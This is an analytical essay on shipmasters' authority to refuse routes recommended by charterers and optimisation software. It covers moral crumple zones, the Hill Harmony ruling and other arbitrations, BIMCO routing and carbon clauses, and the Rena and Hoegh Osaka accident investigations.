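Rasmussen noticed that after an accident it is easy to find someone near the event who broke a rule by following normal practice, and who then faces punishment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control over the technology, which protects the technology's reputation.

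One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave the wrong impression. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks a headline blamed human error.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it, and they had a little over four minutes before the crash. Because the autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. American aviation rules make the pilot in command both "directly responsible" for the aircraft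 and its "final authority". Section 5.2 of the ISM Code likewise gives the master both authority and responsibility.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had identified the fault before the story broke. Elish examines public perception, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability.

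Experiments on blame have had mixed results. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), most research finds that people blame AI systems more than simpler machines but less than humans. Lawsuits may not follow the same pattern, because, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out, the nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue. A ship's master is easy to identify and holds a certificate that a government can suspend.

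A master who expects to take the blame for an accident has more reason to refuse a dangerous route, so blame alone does not explain why a veto goes unused. The moral crumple zone helps to explain why an unusable veto survives, because a company that can point to the master's overriding authority after an accident has less reason to ask beforehand whether the master could use that authority in practice.

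An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests what makes a choice feel real. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise the drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it did not save the drone.

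A master who can only accept or reject one route, and has no time to work out another, is in much the same position as the participants who were given one option. Those participants also made the best decisions, though, because the simulated AI never removed the right answer.

### A detour worth taking that the master does not take

The 200-mile detour discussed above costs $24,400 at 12 knots. If the direct route carried a 0.1% chance of an accident causing a $50 million loss, the expected loss would be $50,000. The $50 million includes the ship, the cargo, the pollution and a monetary value for lives. If the detour removed this risk, it would be worth $25,600 more than it costs.

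The master does not pay for the fuel or the hire. An accident would cost the master the equivalent of $5 million, counting injury or death, the end of a career and possible prosecution, so avoiding a 0.1% risk of one is worth $5,000. But the detour brings a 2% risk of losing a job worth $400,000 in future earnings, an expected loss of $8,000. On these numbers, the master stays on the direct route. If the job risk were 1%, the expected loss would be $4,000 and the master would take the detour.

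The figures are invented, and few masters would do this sum. Many would also give the crew's lives more weight than the $5 million allows. Still, the calculation shows how a detour can be worthwhile overall and a bad bargain for the person who must order it. In general, the detour is worth taking for everyone together if

p × L > C

and worth taking for the master if

p × A > q × J

where p is the chance of an accident, L the total loss, C the cost of the detour, A the master's own loss in an accident, q the chance that the detour costs the master the job, and J the value of that job. With a job risk of 2%, the detour pays for everyone together once the chance of an accident exceeds about 0.05%, but it pays for the master only above 0.16%. Between those two values, a self-interested master has a veto and good reason to use it, but loses by doing so.

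Cutting the job risk to 1% lowers the master's threshold to 0.08%. The two thresholds are equal at a job risk of about 0.6%. Below that, the master orders some detours that cost more than they save. A master with no job risk would avoid any danger, whatever the cost to the charterer. A charterer's objection to complete immunity for masters therefore has some merit.

| Term | Example | What software changes | What institutions change |
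|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident (p) | 0.1% | Sharpens the estimate, or hides the risk behind a single forecast | Training; advice from people with no stake in the arrival time |
| Total loss (L) | $50 million | Little | Ship construction standards, rescue services |
| Cost of the detour (C) | $24,400 | Calculates it and shows it before the decision | Charter terms settle who pays |
| Master's loss in an accident (A) | $5 million | Keeps a record of who followed the advice | Criminal law, licensing, insurance |
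| Chance of losing the job (q) | 2% | Shows each departure to the office, with a price | Protection against dismissal; support from the designated person |
| Value of the job (J) | $400,000 | Little | Length of contracts, demand for masters |

Software cannot dismiss anyone, so its effect on the job risk depends on the company. Staff in one office might complain to the crewing manager about the $24,400 figure, while staff in another might record it as a routine weather cost.

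McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of pressure. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm has recommended one, and suffers an extra personal penalty for departing from the recommendation and turning out to be wrong, including when they play safe and the danger does not materialise. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, then 999 out of 1,000 justified detours will look unnecessary afterwards and would incur the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people follow the algorithm too closely and make too little use of what they know themselves. One of their remedies is for the algorithm to make no recommendation when it is least certain. A routing program could do this by showing two routes with their costs and risks, and marking neither as the best.

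### What a low override rate can mean

All of this suggests that overrides will be rare, but they would also be rare if the software were good. A veto can also work without anyone using it. If a routing desk knows that a master refuses any route with waves above five metres, it will stop proposing such routes, and that master's record will show no refusals. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting overrulings must correct for self-censorship.

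They also distinguish rubber-stamping from restraint, where a principal may understand a proposal, dislike it slightly and let it pass to save her interventions for important matters. A master uses authority well by accepting an uncomfortable but safe route so that the office will listen to a later objection to a dangerous one.

Three hypothetical fleets each receive 1,000 route recommendations. In fleet A, ten routes are dangerous and the masters reject all ten. In fleet B, 100 are dangerous and the masters reject ten of them. Both fleets have an override rate of 1%, but fleet B sails 90 dangerous routes. In fleet C, the shore staff send no dangerous routes because they expect the masters to refuse them, so the override rate is zero even though the veto works perfectly.

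A panel of experienced masters from outside the company could tell these fleets apart by reviewing a random sample of accepted and rejected routes, using only the information available when each decision was made. If the panel would have accepted nearly all the routes the ships followed, the low override rate reflects good recommendations or successful deterrence. If it would have refused many of them, the veto is failing.

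Researchers could learn why masters fail to reject bad routes by observing what changes their behaviour. If masters reject more of these routes after moving to permanent contracts, with the same software and similar weather, fear for their jobs had been holding them back. If they do so only after getting an independent forecast, they had lacked information. If the prospect of refusal deters the routing desk from proposing bad routes, the desk would propose safer routes to masters known for refusing than to other masters, for similar ships in the same weather. Researchers can run a stricter test in a simulator by planting faulty routes among sound ones, though a simulated refusal puts nobody's job at risk. Routing platforms already store much of the data needed for a panel study of real voyages.

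## Contracts and court rulings: what a charterer may order

In the detour example, the master weighed the danger of the direct route against the risk of losing a job, while somebody else paid the $24,400 for extra time and fuel. The charter determines who pays, and much depends on whether choosing the route counts as employment of the ship, which the charterer directs, or navigation, which stays with the master.

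### Employment and navigation

Orders about where to load and discharge, and in what sequence to visit ports, concern employment, while the choice of which side of an island to pass is a matter of navigation. The distinction also allocates risk. *Hill Harmony*, a guide from the UK P&I Club, a shipowners' liability insurer, explains that charterers generally have to indemnify owners for the consequences of obeying employment orders, whereas owners usually bear the risks of navigation. Many charters limit the owners' risk by adopting the Hague or Hague-Visby Rules, two versions of an international code on carrying goods by sea. These excuse owners from liability for loss caused by a master's error in navigation.

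An ocean route has features of both, because it affects how many days of hire the charterer pays for and what seas the ship will meet. The English courts had to classify it as one or the other in a dispute over a bulk carrier called the *Hill Harmony*.

### The Hill Harmony

The ship made two loaded voyages from Vancouver to Japan in 1994, one in January and February and the other in April and May. A weather routing service, Ocean Routes, recommended the great circle, the shortest line over the globe, which crosses the Pacific well to the north, and the charterers ordered the master to take it. Both times he took the rhumb line instead, a more southerly track that keeps to a constant compass course. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, an article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, reports that his choice added about 1,200 miles and 7.7 days to the first voyage, and 900 miles and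 four days to the second.

Whistler had chartered the ship to Kawasaki, which sub-chartered it to Tokai for a time. Tokai deducted the cost of the extra hire and fuel from what it owed Kawasaki, and Kawasaki made the same deductions from what it owed Whistler for both voyages. *The Hill Harmony*, a later article in the same journal, reports that the charterers put their loss at almost $90,000. That is less than $8,000 for each of the 11.7 days lost, including fuel. At the $20,000 a day used in the detour example, hire alone for those days would cost $234,000.

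The master's reason was a stormy crossing on the northern route the previous October, under an earlier charter. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000) mentions typhoons and substantial damage to the ship, but *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?* calls the damage unspecified and the master's statement "somewhat sketchy". The arbitrators heard no oral evidence, so the case for his judgement rested largely on that statement.

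They found for the charterers by a majority. They treated the routing instruction as an employment order, which the master had to follow unless he could justify refusing, and they did not think one bad crossing months earlier was reason enough. They also rejected the defence of an error in navigation, because the master had chosen his route before sailing and had not altered course at sea.

In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke reversed the award. He held that the charterers could decide where the ship went, but that how it got there was a matter of navigation, which included planning the voyage. On this reasoning, the master could have chosen any route, justified or not.

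In May 1999 the Court of Appeal also found for the owners' side, but on narrower grounds. It held that the master could take any usual and reasonable route, and that a good-faith decision to avoid bad weather counted as navigation even if he made it in port. For the next year and a half, honest concern for the ship was enough to justify a master's choice of route.

In December 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest English appeal court, restored the arbitrators' award. Lord Bingham held that charterers may direct the route between two ports, "subject to safety considerations and the specific terms of the charter". Lord Hobhouse reasoned that the duty of utmost despatch already required the owners to complete each voyage without avoidable delay, so an order to take the shortest route added nothing to that duty. It was in any case an order about the ship's employment, because the choice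 of ocean route affects the ship's schedule and earning capacity. The arbitrators had found the ship fit for the northern route, which 360 vessels had followed over three months. Lord Hobhouse rejected the master's explanation: "It was not a good reason that he preferred to sail through calm waters" (extracts in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter*, 2001).

The navigation defence failed too, because it did not cover a choice to disregard the charterers' orders and the duty of despatch. But Lord Hobhouse said that the master remains responsible for the safety of the ship, crew and cargo. The master may disobey an order that exposes the ship to a risk "which the owners have not agreed to bear", and in extreme situations he must.

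### A reason that stands up afterwards

The Court of Appeal's rule required the master to be sincere, whereas the Lords' rule requires him to have a safety reason that an arbitrator will accept months or years later. If he has none, the owner pays. *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, a case summary on a legal website, states that the master's own perception of the route's safety "was not determinative".

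SOLAS regulation V/34-1 still protects the master's professional judgement, but the charter determines who pays for the master's decision. The charterer can deduct hire after the master exercises that judgement.

Recent arbitrations suggest what kind of reason a tribunal will accept. In the Terneuzen case, the tribunal accepted a decision based on the weather during that voyage. The owners had a weaker case in the Japanese dispute, London Arbitration 11/25, over a ship bound from Qingdao in China to Nanaimo in Canada. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 11/25* (2025) lists among the issues whether the ship went through Japan's Kanmon Strait to avoid a storm or to change crew at Wakayama. The charter allowed one crew change, at Nagasaki. The tribunal refused to accept a weather report obtained afterwards. Lester Aldridge traces that decision to the principle in *The Hill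 Harmony*.

A master's safest reason for refusing an order therefore concerns conditions on the particular voyage. Optimisation platforms store forecasts, so a master can prove such a reason more easily than in 1994, when the master of the *Hill Harmony* had little evidence except his memory.

It is harder to judge when moderately bad weather justifies refusing a route. Lord Hobhouse observed that "Vessels are designed and built to be able to sail safely in heavy weather", but the published extracts give no wave height above which a master has good reason to refuse. A limit set in routing software can become that threshold by accident. If the charterer has set a limit of six metres and the forecast is 5.8, a master who refuses has to argue that a route inside the limit was unsafe for this ship with this cargo. The charterer can point to the limit, and perhaps to other ships that took the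 same route.

Such a comparison can be persuasive. Lord Hobhouse cited the 360 vessels as evidence that the northern route was the usual one, and they did support that conclusion. A count of this kind is weaker evidence that a route is safe, and weaker still if masters take the route mainly because software recommends it, since masters who follow the same program's advice are not making separate judgements about the weather.

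Charterers have a good answer to complaints about the ruling. After the Court of Appeal's decision, *Rights to Routes*, another article in the Quarterly, warned that charterers without a special clause would be "at the mercy of masters and/or owners". Since the charterer pays for both time and fuel, a master free to choose any reasonable route could choose one that suits the owner at the charterer's expense. The worry was not new. Brick Court Chambers' *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness* describes a 1915 case in which a master put into Corunna, in Spain, and stayed for 23 days, partly because he was reluctant to cross the Bay of Biscay in winter. The court did not accept that the resulting damage to the cargo came from an error in navigation. UK P&I Club also stresses that after *The Hill Harmony* a master can still alter course for safety, refuse a port he considers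 unsafe and leave one that becomes unsafe.

A rough calculation with invented figures supports the charterers. If the owner sees a one-in-four chance that arbitrators will reject the master's reason for the $24,400 detour, the expected cost to the owner is $6,100 before legal fees. If the owner would bear only a fifth of the $50 million accident loss, avoiding a 0.1% risk of the accident is worth $10,000, so a self-interested owner should back the master. The ruling does more damage where the owner fears losing the charterer's future business, because a tribunal's approval of the detour would not bring that business back.

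### Routing and carbon clauses

The parties can change these rules by contract, and many use clauses drafted by BIMCO, a large association of shipowners and other shipping companies. BIMCO's *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006) follows *The Hill Harmony* in letting the master leave the route on reasonable safety grounds. It also distinguishes instructions from information. The ship takes the customary route unless the charterers instruct otherwise, but the master does not have to follow weather routing information that they supply. He must still comply with the routing service's reporting procedure, so the service receives data from the ship even if he ignores its advice.

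Carbon rules led to a more demanding contract clause. Since 2023, ships of more than 5,000 gross tons have had to track their Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII), the carbon dioxide emitted in a year divided by the ship's cargo capacity and the distance it sailed. Each ship receives a yearly rating from A to E. A time charterer's orders largely determine this rating, and Steamship Mutual's *BIMCO CII Operations Clause for Time Charter Parties 2022* (2022) notes that BIMCO's CII clause treats charterers as primarily responsible for emissions.

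BIMCO's *CII Operations Clause for Time Charter Parties 2022* (2022) requires owners to exercise due diligence to operate the ship in a way that minimises fuel consumption. This includes "making optimal use" of any aids the charterers provide, "such as weather routing, voyage optimisation and performance monitoring systems". The clause does not define optimal use. A charterer might argue that a master who rejects four routes in ten is not making optimal use of the system, and cite the platform's record of acceptances as evidence. The owner could reply that using a system well includes knowing when it is wrong. The owner's reading fits the rest of the clause better, because the next paragraph lets the master leave the most fuel-efficient route for safety.

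The clause also provides for just-in-time arrival, in which a ship adjusts its speed to reach port when the berth is ready. Charterers may order a speed, an engine setting or an arrival time in writing, and the master must comply, subject to his duties to protect the ship, crew, cargo and sea. The order may not take the ship outside its safe operational limits. Because the clause lets charterers "adjust" speed, they may order the ship to go faster as well as slower, provided they keep their own carbon promises.

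| Text | What the charterer may direct | When the master may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hill Harmony*, 2000 | The ocean route | When there is a good safety reason; a preference for calm water is not one |
| BIMCO routing clause, 2006 | The route, if the charterer gives an instruction; routing information does not bind | On "reasonable grounds to believe" that the route will compromise safe navigation |
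| BIMCO carbon clause, 2022, on speed | Speed, engine setting, daily fuel use or arrival time, in writing | When duties to the ship, crew, cargo or marine environment require it |
| BIMCO carbon clause, 2022, on route | The route; without an instruction, the most fuel-efficient one | On reasonable grounds to believe that the route endangers navigation, the ship, the crew or the working of equipment |

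All these texts preserve the master's judgement, and the route clauses also require reasonable grounds for it. It is fair to require this of a professional, but it gives someone ashore a reason to review those grounds afterwards.

A safety detour hardly affects the carbon rating. In the earlier example, the ship burns about 87 kilograms of fuel per mile at 12 knots on both the direct route and the detour, which is 200 miles longer, because the detour adds miles as well as fuel. If the master has to speed up to keep the original arrival time, consumption rises nearly 10%, to about 96 kilograms per mile. Bad weather on the direct route would also raise consumption per mile. So the fixed arrival time harms the rating, and a charterer who blames the detour for a poor rating has probably misread the formula. The formula does not help with the duty to take the most fuel-efficient route, since the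 detour still burns 18 tonnes more in total.

The carbon clause gives owners their own veto over the charterers' orders. If the ship is heading for a worse carbon figure than the parties agreed, the owners must warn the charterers, and if the trend continues they can demand a written plan for the next voyage. The parties then have two working days for each step of sending the plan, objecting to it and agreeing on a new one. Until the parties agree, the owners may disregard the charterers' orders and slow the ship down, "with the Vessel remaining on hire throughout".

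The clause contains no such promise for a master who leaves the route because of a storm. Whether hire continues in that case depends on the rest of the charter, and the parties in the Terneuzen case had to arbitrate the point. Adding a few words to the clause would give refusals on safety grounds the protection that refusals on carbon grounds already have. BIMCO lists shipowners, ship managers, charterers, insurers and lawyers among the clause's drafters, but no seafarers' organisation. The agreed carbon values in the clause run only to the end of 2026, so parties with longer charters have to negotiate new values and could settle the question of hire at the same time.

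### When a program's output becomes an order

The headnotes of the 2025 London awards on disputed routes mention weather routing companies but not optimisation software. *The Hill Harmony* offers some guidance. In that case, Ocean Routes produced the routing instructions, and no clause in the charter required the owners to follow its advice. The Lords nevertheless treated the route as the charterers' order because the charterers had told the master to sail it. By the same reasoning, a route from a program binds the master once the charterer adopts it as an instruction.

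Frequent updates make that test difficult to apply. A master may receive a signed voyage order on Monday and then a revised track every day from a system that the charterer pays for. If each revision is an order, the master needs a safety reason to decline it. If the revisions are only information, the 2006 clause lets the master ignore them, though the charterer may still complain of delay. Orders and information are harder to tell apart when an AI agent sends the voyage plans and handles the master's replies, since both kinds of message may look the same. The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing in the charter that only a message from a named person counts as an order.

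### Speed claims and the routing company's data

A charterer who cannot prove disobedience may still have a claim about performance. In a speed and consumption warranty, the owner promises that the ship can make, for example, 13 knots on a stated amount of fuel in good weather. Conventus Law's *UK performance assessment methods re evaluated* describes a fairly standard definition of good weather from the 2022 High Court case *The Divinegate*: winds up to Beaufort force 4, a slight sea and no adverse current. The warranty does not cover hours of rough weather, so in principle it leaves a master free to slow down in a storm.

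In practice the parties argue about which hours had rough weather. Krikris, analysing published awards, explains that the dispute typically starts when the charterers' routing company submits a performance report. The firm that recommended the route may therefore also provide the evidence against the ship.

Judges and arbitrators have been sceptical of such reports. Many routing companies apply a "current factor", which removes the help a ship received from a favourable current. According to Kennedys' *In search of clarity*, the judge in *The Divinegate*, Clare Ambrose, ruled that this factor may not be applied unless the charter provides for it. She accepted that a party may prove a loss by another method, but only if that method is reliable and consistent with the warranty.

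Adjusting for current can be worth thousands of dollars on a single voyage. Suppose a ship makes 13 knots in good weather with half a knot of help from the current. Without the adjustment, it meets a 13-knot warranty exactly. With the adjustment, its speed is only 12.5 knots. If a tribunal applied that speed to a voyage of 4,200 miles, the ship would appear to have lost almost 13 hours, or about $10,800 at $20,000 a day, even though the master had done nothing differently.

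In EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 15/23* (2023), the tribunal rejected a routing company's analysis partly because the company had counted two-metre waves as a slight sea. The owners still lost money because a fouled hull and propeller had slowed the ship. In EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 29/22* (2022), the charterers argued that a separate weather routing clause replaced the warranty's definition of good weather. The tribunal disagreed, so hiring a routing company did not entitle the charterers to use the company's definitions.

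Ships' records are not always more reliable than routing companies' data. EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 32/22* (2022) describes a log that exaggerated the sea and swell. The routing company's data came from reliable sources, but its method departed from the charter, and the charterers' claim still failed. In another case, reported in West P&I's *Briefcases Waypoints Issue 03*, the tribunal preferred the weather recorded in the ship's logs to the routing company's account. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 7/25* (2025) lists the same kind of dispute between master and routing company among its issues.

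Exaggeration in the log can also weaken the master's veto. A charterer has grounds to distrust a log full of rough weather, because it helps the owner defeat a speed claim. But the same log is the master's best evidence when he turns away from a storm, and it will be less convincing if he has slightly overstated the wind on ordinary days. Independent forecasts and automatic wind records would help honest masters, even if the charterer's software collects them.

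These awards should reassure anyone who fears that tribunals simply accept a program's figures, but they take time to obtain. In *The Hill Harmony* and London Arbitration 11/25, the charterers withheld the money first and left the other side to claim it. Many owners would probably not contest a modest deduction, and a master who caused one might be criticised even if a tribunal would have found the deduction improper.

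### Complaints about the master

The New York Produce Exchange form's clause on complaints about the captain links such a deduction to the master's job. Under the clause, the owners decide whether to replace a master. The clause has a legitimate use, since a charterer who has hired a ship for two years needs some remedy against a master who is drunk or incompetent.

But the form makes no exception for decisions taken on safety grounds. A charterer could describe three rejected routes in a month as poor conduct and attach the platform's figures for time and fuel. A proper investigation would compare each rejection with the forecast the master had, but an owner who wants the next charter might find it easier to send the master on leave. In the earlier calculation, the clause raises the chance that the master will lose the job over a detour, even if no tribunal finds the detour unjustified.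 Seafarers have also reported, in confidence, clauses that let a charterer demand a master's removal more directly.

SOLAS gives the master an argument against this use of the clause. A complaint made after the voyage does not prevent the decision it concerns, but it may "restrict" the next one if the master knows that another detour will bring another complaint. Standard war-risk clauses protect refusal more than the complaint clause does, though they cover only a narrow class of dangers.

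### The owner's liability for a bad plan

One line of English cases gives shipowners reason to be cautious. In May 2011 the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving Xiamen in China. The crew had an official notice warning that many depths outside the marked channel were shallower than charted, but they had not written the warning on the chart or in the passage plan. The master left the channel and the ship hit a shoal. Salvage cost about $9.5 million. Some cargo owners refused to pay their share, about $800,000, and the shipowners sued them.

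The owners relied on the defence of an error in navigation. In *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, Lord Hamblen (2021) accepted for a unanimous Supreme Court that preparing a passage plan is a matter of navigation. The owners still lost, even though they had hired a competent master and given him everything he needed. The dangerously defective plan made the ship unseaworthy when it sailed, and the navigation defence does not excuse a failure to take proper care to make a ship seaworthy.

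Lord Hamblen relied on an earlier case in which a shipowner was held liable for a mistake by a reputable repair firm. The owner's duty covers the work, whoever does it. That reasoning could extend to a plan that a master copies from routing software without checking it, although the crew of the *Libra* had drawn up their plan themselves. The navigation defence still covers mistakes made during the voyage, unless they result from the owner's lack of a proper system for carrying out and monitoring the plan. An owner who lets a program rewrite the route every day at sea, with no procedure for checking the changes, could therefore lose the defence.

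This gives the owner a financial reason to want a master who checks routes and rejects bad ones. The claim in *The Hill Harmony* was for less than $90,000, while after the *Libra* grounded, its owners claimed about $13 million in total from the cargo interests. But nearly every detour brings the smaller cost, while the larger one follows only a rare accident.

### Masters who comply without a dispute

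The case law leaves out masters who followed a recommended route against their own judgement, and it does not reliably count refusals either. Some charterers accept a detour and pay for it, and some owners accept the deduction. Most disputes that go further end in private arbitration, and Nordisk's *The Divinegate* (2022) complains that different arbitrators reach conflicting conclusions on speed claims. UK P&I Club expected masters to disagree with the routing of a whole voyage only rarely, but it gave no figures. Small daily course changes also offer many more occasions for disagreement than one route chosen in Vancouver.

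The closest these cases come to a compliance rate is the figure of 360 vessels that took the northern route across the Pacific, but the House of Lords did not need to consider how many of their masters would have preferred the southern route.

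## Accident investigations: schedules and charterers' plans

Masters who follow a plan they doubt, even though they could refuse it, rarely appear in case law, but some appear in accident reports. These reports are some of the best evidence about such masters because, after a wreck, investigators question the crew, recover bridge recordings and study the messages between ship and shore.

### The *Rena* and the three o'clock pilot

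The container ship *Rena* struck Astrolabe Reef, off the New Zealand port of Tauranga, at 2.14 a.m. on 5 October 2011. It was travelling at 17 knots, and its engine and instruments were working properly. It later broke in two, and about 200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil spilled into the sea. The official account is the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Container ship MV Rena grounding on Astrolabe Reef, 5 October 2011* (2014).

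The Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC) had the ship on time charter, but the master chose the arrival time. Before leaving Napier, further down the coast, he asked the second mate, the navigating officer, how long the passage would take. He told the shipping agent to expect the ship at 2.30 a.m., and after sailing he changed this to 3.00 a.m. Neither estimate allowed for the current, which usually runs against ships heading up that coast. The master learned about the current from notes on the chart after he had left Napier.

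Large ships can enter Tauranga only at certain states of the tide, so he could have reported a later arrival and waited for the next suitable one without refusing any order. If that was the afternoon high water at 2.32 p.m., the wait would have been about eleven and a half hours and cost some $9,600 at the $20,000 a day used in the earlier examples. The New Zealand government put the cost of the clean-up at $108 million, according to Claims Journal.

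The master tried to save time on the route instead. He redrew the course to pass closer to the Mahia Peninsula, then told the second mate to keep inshore of the new line. He also let the second mate leave the planned track on either side to look for weaker current, without setting a limit, and at one point the ship was more than five miles inshore of the plan. The last short cut came after midnight, when the second mate decided to pass Astrolabe Reef at one mile, although the plan kept the ship two miles north of it. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission estimates that this would have saved about one minute.

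There is little sign of outside pressure. At 12.15 a.m. the harbour control room told the ship by radio that 3.00 was the latest time it could take a pilot, the local navigator who guides ships into port, and asked for best speed. The bridge recorder picked up the second mate repeatedly calculating the time and distance to the pilot station. But MSC denied pressing the master to catch that tide, and said it needed to know only which tide he would catch so that it could order labour for the cargo. The master confirmed this. The Commission concluded that he had put himself and his officers under pressure by miscalculating the passage.

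MSC had an obvious interest in denying that it had applied pressure. The master agreed that it had not, which went against his own interest, since a demanding charterer would have given him an excuse. His word would otherwise carry little weight. gCaptain's *Rena Grounding Final Report Reveals Errors, Lack of Oversight* recounts that a court sentenced him and the second mate to seven months in prison each, and the charges included altering the ship's documents after the grounding.

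The Commission's main findings concern poor seamanship. The second mate turned the ship in small steps over half an hour and went five degrees past the heading he needed. He also ignored the current, wind and compass error, which together took the ship another two or three degrees towards the reef. At 17 knots, an error of eight degrees carries a ship about 0.95 miles sideways in 24 minutes, roughly the time between the end of the turn and the grounding. That is almost all of the one-mile clearance he had allowed. With the original two miles, the same errors might have led only to a near miss and no investigation.

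Others on board also missed chances to catch the error. The master agreed to the short cut by telephone just after the second mate woke him, and then took control without studying the chart. A seaman came to plot the two o'clock position, which would have shown the ship heading for the reef, but the two officers were leaning over the chart and he did not want to interrupt them. Fatigue may have contributed, but the Commission could not tell how much, partly because the same two officers had handed over the watch in much the same way on other voyages.

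The company had an earlier chance to notice these habits. In April 2011 its designated person ashore, himself a qualified master, spent four days on board auditing the ship. He found that the crew checked the compass too seldom but recorded no other fault in navigation or watchkeeping. Documents recovered after the wreck show that, during the audit, the crew were breaking the company's rules on planning voyages and fixing the ship's position.

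Today's voyage optimisation software would probably have prevented the first mistake, because it includes currents in its arrival estimates. With a forecast arrival of, say, 3.40 a.m., the master would have known before sailing that he would miss the tide. But such software can also keep showing a crew how many minutes late they are, and the second mate was already preoccupied with that figure.

### The *Hoegh Osaka* and a loading plan made for another voyage

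On the evening of 3 January 2015, the car carrier *Hoegh Osaka* left Southampton for Bremerhaven. About an hour later it heeled more than 40 degrees in a turn and drifted onto a sandbank. One crew member was seriously hurt. The ship had too much weight high up and too little low down. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *listing, flooding and grounding of Hoegh Osaka* (2016) gives the official account.

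The plan came from the shipowner, Hoegh Autoliners. A separate company, Wallem, managed the ship and supplied the crew. The ship usually loaded in Germany first and in Southampton last. In December 2014 the owner made Southampton the first stop because of a "commercial preference" to load the cargo there before the end of the year. Delays on the previous voyage then made that date impossible, but Southampton remained the first stop.

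The owner's port captain, an employee who plans and supervises loading, had already prepared the loading plans and did not change them. Dockworkers in Southampton therefore filled the upper decks and left space lower down for heavy machinery that the ship had not yet collected. The ship was also low on fuel, which it stored near the bottom of the hull, because it was due to take on 1,950 tonnes in Hamburg.

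| Time | Event | What the ship's officers could still change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December | The owner tells the master that Southampton will come first | The whole loading plan |
| 2 January, evening | The master receives the plan by email | The plan, before any cargo moves |
| 3 January, 5.50 a.m. | The chief officer, who is responsible for the cargo, learns that the plan has arrived; loading starts half an hour later | The position of the cargo, if they stop the dockworkers |
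| During the day | The port captain adds cargo without telling the master or the chief officer | The extra cargo, which the chief officer notices |
| About 7.30 p.m. | The final cargo list arrives and the pilot boards; lifting the stern ramp tilts the ship by about 7 degrees instead of the usual 1 or 2 | The departure time, and therefore the cargo |
| 8.06 p.m. | The ship leaves the berth | Only the ballast, seawater pumped into tanks to add weight |
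| 8.25 p.m. | The chief officer starts to calculate stability from the cargo actually loaded | Only the ballast |
| 9.09 p.m. | The ship heels over | Nothing |

The master could have refused to sail until the chief officer had finished that calculation. The chief officer had given him some reassurance that morning by doing a version of it with the planned cargo and telling him that the ship was stable enough. But the result was already lower than the chief officer expected, and the port captain then added 112 vehicles and machines, bringing the cargo to about 15% above the planned weight. Once the ship was under way, the master telephoned the chief officer to say that it did "not feel right", and the chief officer replied that he was working on the calculation.

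The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reported that car carriers commonly sailed before anyone had calculated their final stability, "for reasons of efficiency", and that the final cargo figures sometimes arrived after departure. Southampton was usually the last European port on the route, which encouraged staff to fill every space. MAIB's narrative of the day mentions no order to sail by a particular time and no threat to the master. Its evidence about the wider trade came from witnesses and anecdotes, and the investigators judged it insufficient to recommend a new international rule.

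The chief officer had no experience of challenging the port captain, who saw little value in involving him in decisions. The chief officer regarded the port captain as the owner's representative and did not feel authorised or obliged to question the plan. MAIB partly attributes this deference to his nationality, citing research on attitudes to status in a multinational company, which is weak evidence about one Indian officer. MAIB also gives the simpler reason that he had seen similar plans for Southampton carried out without trouble.

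The company manuals made the master ultimately responsible for the cargo, but the owner's cargo manual allowed either the port captain or the master to approve a change to the loading plan. This allowed the port captain to add about 617 tonnes without informing anyone on the ship. Wallem's safety management system required the crew to comply strictly with that manual but did not define the port captain's role. The port captain made the main decisions about cargo but was largely outside the ship's safety system, as routing software can be when a time charterer pays for it.

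The ship's computer could calculate its stability, but the chief officer was giving it poor data. All but one of the ballast gauges had been out of order for months, so he estimated how much water was in the tanks. The cargo list counted every Land Rover vehicle as two tonnes, although the 564 Range Rovers on board weighed about 2.5 tonnes each and the loading company's scanners had recorded the true weights. He also left out the height of each vehicle's centre of gravity above the deck. He had ticked all 213 boxes on five safety checklists, including one for a sea passage that had not yet begun.

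Afterwards, the port operator asked pilots to confirm the ship's stability with the master before departure, according to the magazine Motor Boat & Yachting. This may help more than another checklist, because the pilot has no stake in the cargo and asks while the ship can still stay at the berth.

### When a refusal would have counted

Both masters kept their right under SOLAS to refuse. No one forbade either of them to object, and neither investigation describes anyone blocking a decision that the master tried to make.

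In both cases, other people had begun to rely on the plan before the danger was clear. The *Rena*'s master gave an estimated arrival time, and harbour staff then expected the ship at that hour. On the *Hoegh Osaka*, the cargo was in place and the pilot was on board when the final figures arrived. Objecting early would have been easy, but nobody on board yet knew what was wrong. By the time the officers had better information, objecting meant changing arrangements that other people had made.

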